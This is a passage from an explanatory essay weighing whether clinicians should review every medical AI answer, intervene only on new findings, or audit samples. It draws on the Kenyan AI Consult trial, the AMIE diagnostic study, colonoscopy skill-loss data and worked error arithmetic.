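The Kenyan trial that Ranji cited is one of the largest since then. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how AI Consult read clinicians' notes during nearly 10,000 visits to 16 primary care clinics and displayed a warning when it found a possible problem. One clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, then saw a yellow box with an instruction to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

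In that case, the clinician and the AI together did what neither could have done alone, because she would have sent the boy home and the AI could not use a stethoscope. Across the whole trial, however, the AI did not reduce the rate of treatment failure, and no patient's care depended on its judgement alone.

A study in 16 Kenyan clinics, cited in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), also provides a rare estimate of how often clinicians catch harmful AI advice in practice. The AI made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, most often by suggesting an unsuitable drug or leaving out a critical diagnosis. Clinicians followed the advice fully or partly in 59% of those visits, although follow-up found that no patient came to harm as a result. If clinicians made the right decision in the other 41%, their check prevented more errors than it caused as long as they wrongly rejected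 or changed fewer than 3.5% of the AI's acceptable recommendations. The cited figures do not include how often they did so, which leaves it unknown whether the check improved on the AI alone.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a hundred patients at a Boston primary care practice exchanged typed messages with AMIE, a Google AI system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

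A physician watched each conversation live on a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The physician had to stop it if the patient was at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else, if the AI caused significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The study began with a ten-patient pilot, followed by a planned pause to review the transcripts.

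No supervising physician stopped a conversation, but with 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors spoke up three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek urgent help, and once because AMIE had referred to a past operation as a future one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

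AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and its first choice matched that diagnosis for 55. Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' about equally, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cheaper. Clinicians could read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so the two sets of diagnoses were not independent. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE could be scored as correct for agreeing with a clinician it had influenced.

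The patients were also easier than a typical clinic's, because the researchers excluded emergencies, pregnancy, mental health problems and anyone with more than one main complaint. Even so, two patients raised an excluded problem during the chat that differed from the complaint the clinic had recorded. An AI working without a clinician would have to handle such patients too.

### Loss of skill

The formula treats c as fixed, but regular use of AI could lower it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

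The fall in detection is large enough to matter to patients, but the study compared different patients at different times and had no centres that went without AI throughout. A change in workload or in who came for the test could explain some of the fall. The study measured how well doctors find growths without AI, so it doesn't directly show how well they notice growths that an AI misses. The two skills are probably related, since a doctor who has learned to wait for a mark on the screen may search less carefully everywhere else.

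If c also fell by about a fifth, from 40% to 32%, the limit on w for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time would drop from 4.4% to 3.6%. The limit would be much lower for an AI that is wrong only 2% of the time. Loss of skill is therefore a weaker reason to remove the check than the AI's accuracy is. It better supports keeping clinicians in practice, because they will still have to manage when the system is down or a patient has a problem the AI was never tested on.

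Nobody knows whether diagnostic reasoning declines in the same way. Most trials of language models last a single session, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their pooled results do not show what happens to skills over time. The risk may be greatest for trainees, who might never acquire the skill. Junior pathologists gained the most from AI in the lung trial, so hospitals have a reason to offer it to the people with the most left to learn. A hospital could have clinicians diagnose some cases unaided every month and track the results, which would also keep its estimate of shared errors current.

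### Should clinicians step aside?

The evidence supports part of what Emanuel and colleagues claim. On well-defined tasks where the AI has all the relevant information and is clearly more accurate, letting a clinician make the final choice usually lowers accuracy. The meta-analyses, the lung trial and the NOHARM study are all consistent with this, despite their different weaknesses.

But even when these studies tested "AI alone", people had already done much of the work, so the studies compare two ways of making only the last decision. In NOHARM, a physician had already met the patient, decided which facts mattered and written the question. In the lung trial, someone had taken the tissue sample and chosen what to ask about it.

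Scoring the final answer can also hide what clinicians do with advice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that most studies treat advice as something to accept or reject, although even a wrong suggestion can lead a clinician to run a useful test. Suppose the assistant wrongly suggests heart failure for the woman with the clot in her lung. Heart failure often makes both legs swell, so the physician looks at them and finds that only one is swollen, which points to a clot. A study could not measure this benefit if its vignette already described her legs.

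Hospitals could also divide the work between the clinician and the AI, rather than have the clinician reconsider everything or take no part. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task. In the 2026 update, studies that divided the work had better results, though they may have differed in other ways. For diagnosis, the clinician could concentrate on examining the patient and overrule the AI only on the basis of information it did not have.

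In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong 20 times. A clinician who reconsiders every answer might correct eight errors but spoil 20 right answers, leaving 12 more errors than the AI alone. A clinician who intervenes only after finding something new might correct five and spoil two, leaving three fewer. The rule of intervening only on new findings needs a trial, and it would fail when the AI had all the facts and still reasoned badly. But it relies on clinicians to find information the AI lacks, which they are best placed to do, and it would have worked for the woman with the clot if someone had examined her legs.

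### Reviewing every case or auditing a sample

Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move from having clinicians review every AI output to having them audit the AI systems, because AI will produce more advice than people can carefully read. Unlike a review before treatment, an audit of past cases cannot protect the patients whose cases it examines unless someone contacts them in time, but it can reveal a fault that would otherwise affect later patients.

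A hospital's AI assistant might give 50,000 answers a year, of which 1,000 (2%) are wrong. Reviewing every answer for three minutes would take clinicians 2,500 hours. If they corrected 40% of the errors but also changed 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, they would fix 400 errors and introduce 980. A specialist who audited 1,000 randomly chosen answers for 15 minutes each would spend 250 hours and find about 20 errors, enough to show that the error rate is probably between 1% and 3%.

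The audit's value depends on whether errors repeat. For example, the assistant might make one particular mistake in every 500 answers, or 100 times a year. On average, the auditor would first see it after about six months, when about 50 patients had received the wrong answer. If the auditor recognised it and the developer fixed it at once, the next 50 patients would avoid it. Clinicians who catch 40% of errors would correct 40 of the 100 over the year, and could start with the first patient. But they might catch none if they tend to make the same mistake as the AI.

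Random audits often miss rare but dangerous mistakes. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 30,000. Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of judging AI safety by expert review of samples, and offer benchmarks as a way to look for dangerous failures before they reach patients. A hospital can also audit more heavily where harm is likely, for example among patients who return within days or whose treatment would be dangerous if the diagnosis were wrong. It would still need some random cases to estimate the overall error rate.

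Auditors and reviewers also struggle to find out what the right answer was. Eight weeks after the patients' visits in Boston, tests had confirmed fewer than half of the final diagnoses. Auditors can judge whether the advice was reasonable given the information available, but for many patients they will never learn whether it was correct.

The lung study suggests that when the AI is highly confident a sample is cancerous, the case could skip the second pathologist but not the first. This would have removed the second review for 68.8% of biopsies and 83.0% of samples examined during surgery, with at least 99% of the AI's cancer diagnoses in those cases correct. Samples that the AI classified as benign would still get the usual review, which matters because a missed cancer is the more dangerous error. The researchers set the 99% requirement in advance but chose the confidence cut-offs using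 the same patients' results, so the cut-offs need testing on new patients.

An audit can also measure the clinician's check. If a hospital stores the AI's answer and the clinician's final decision for each sampled case, and a specialist judges both, the hospital can estimate e, c and w for its own staff and current model. The estimate of c will be rough. If clinicians corrected eight of the 20 errors in a sample of 1,000 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The estimate of w will be much more precise because it rests on the other 980 cases, so a hospital could find out fairly quickly whether its clinicians are changing too many right answers to wrong ones for their check to improve on an accurate AI.
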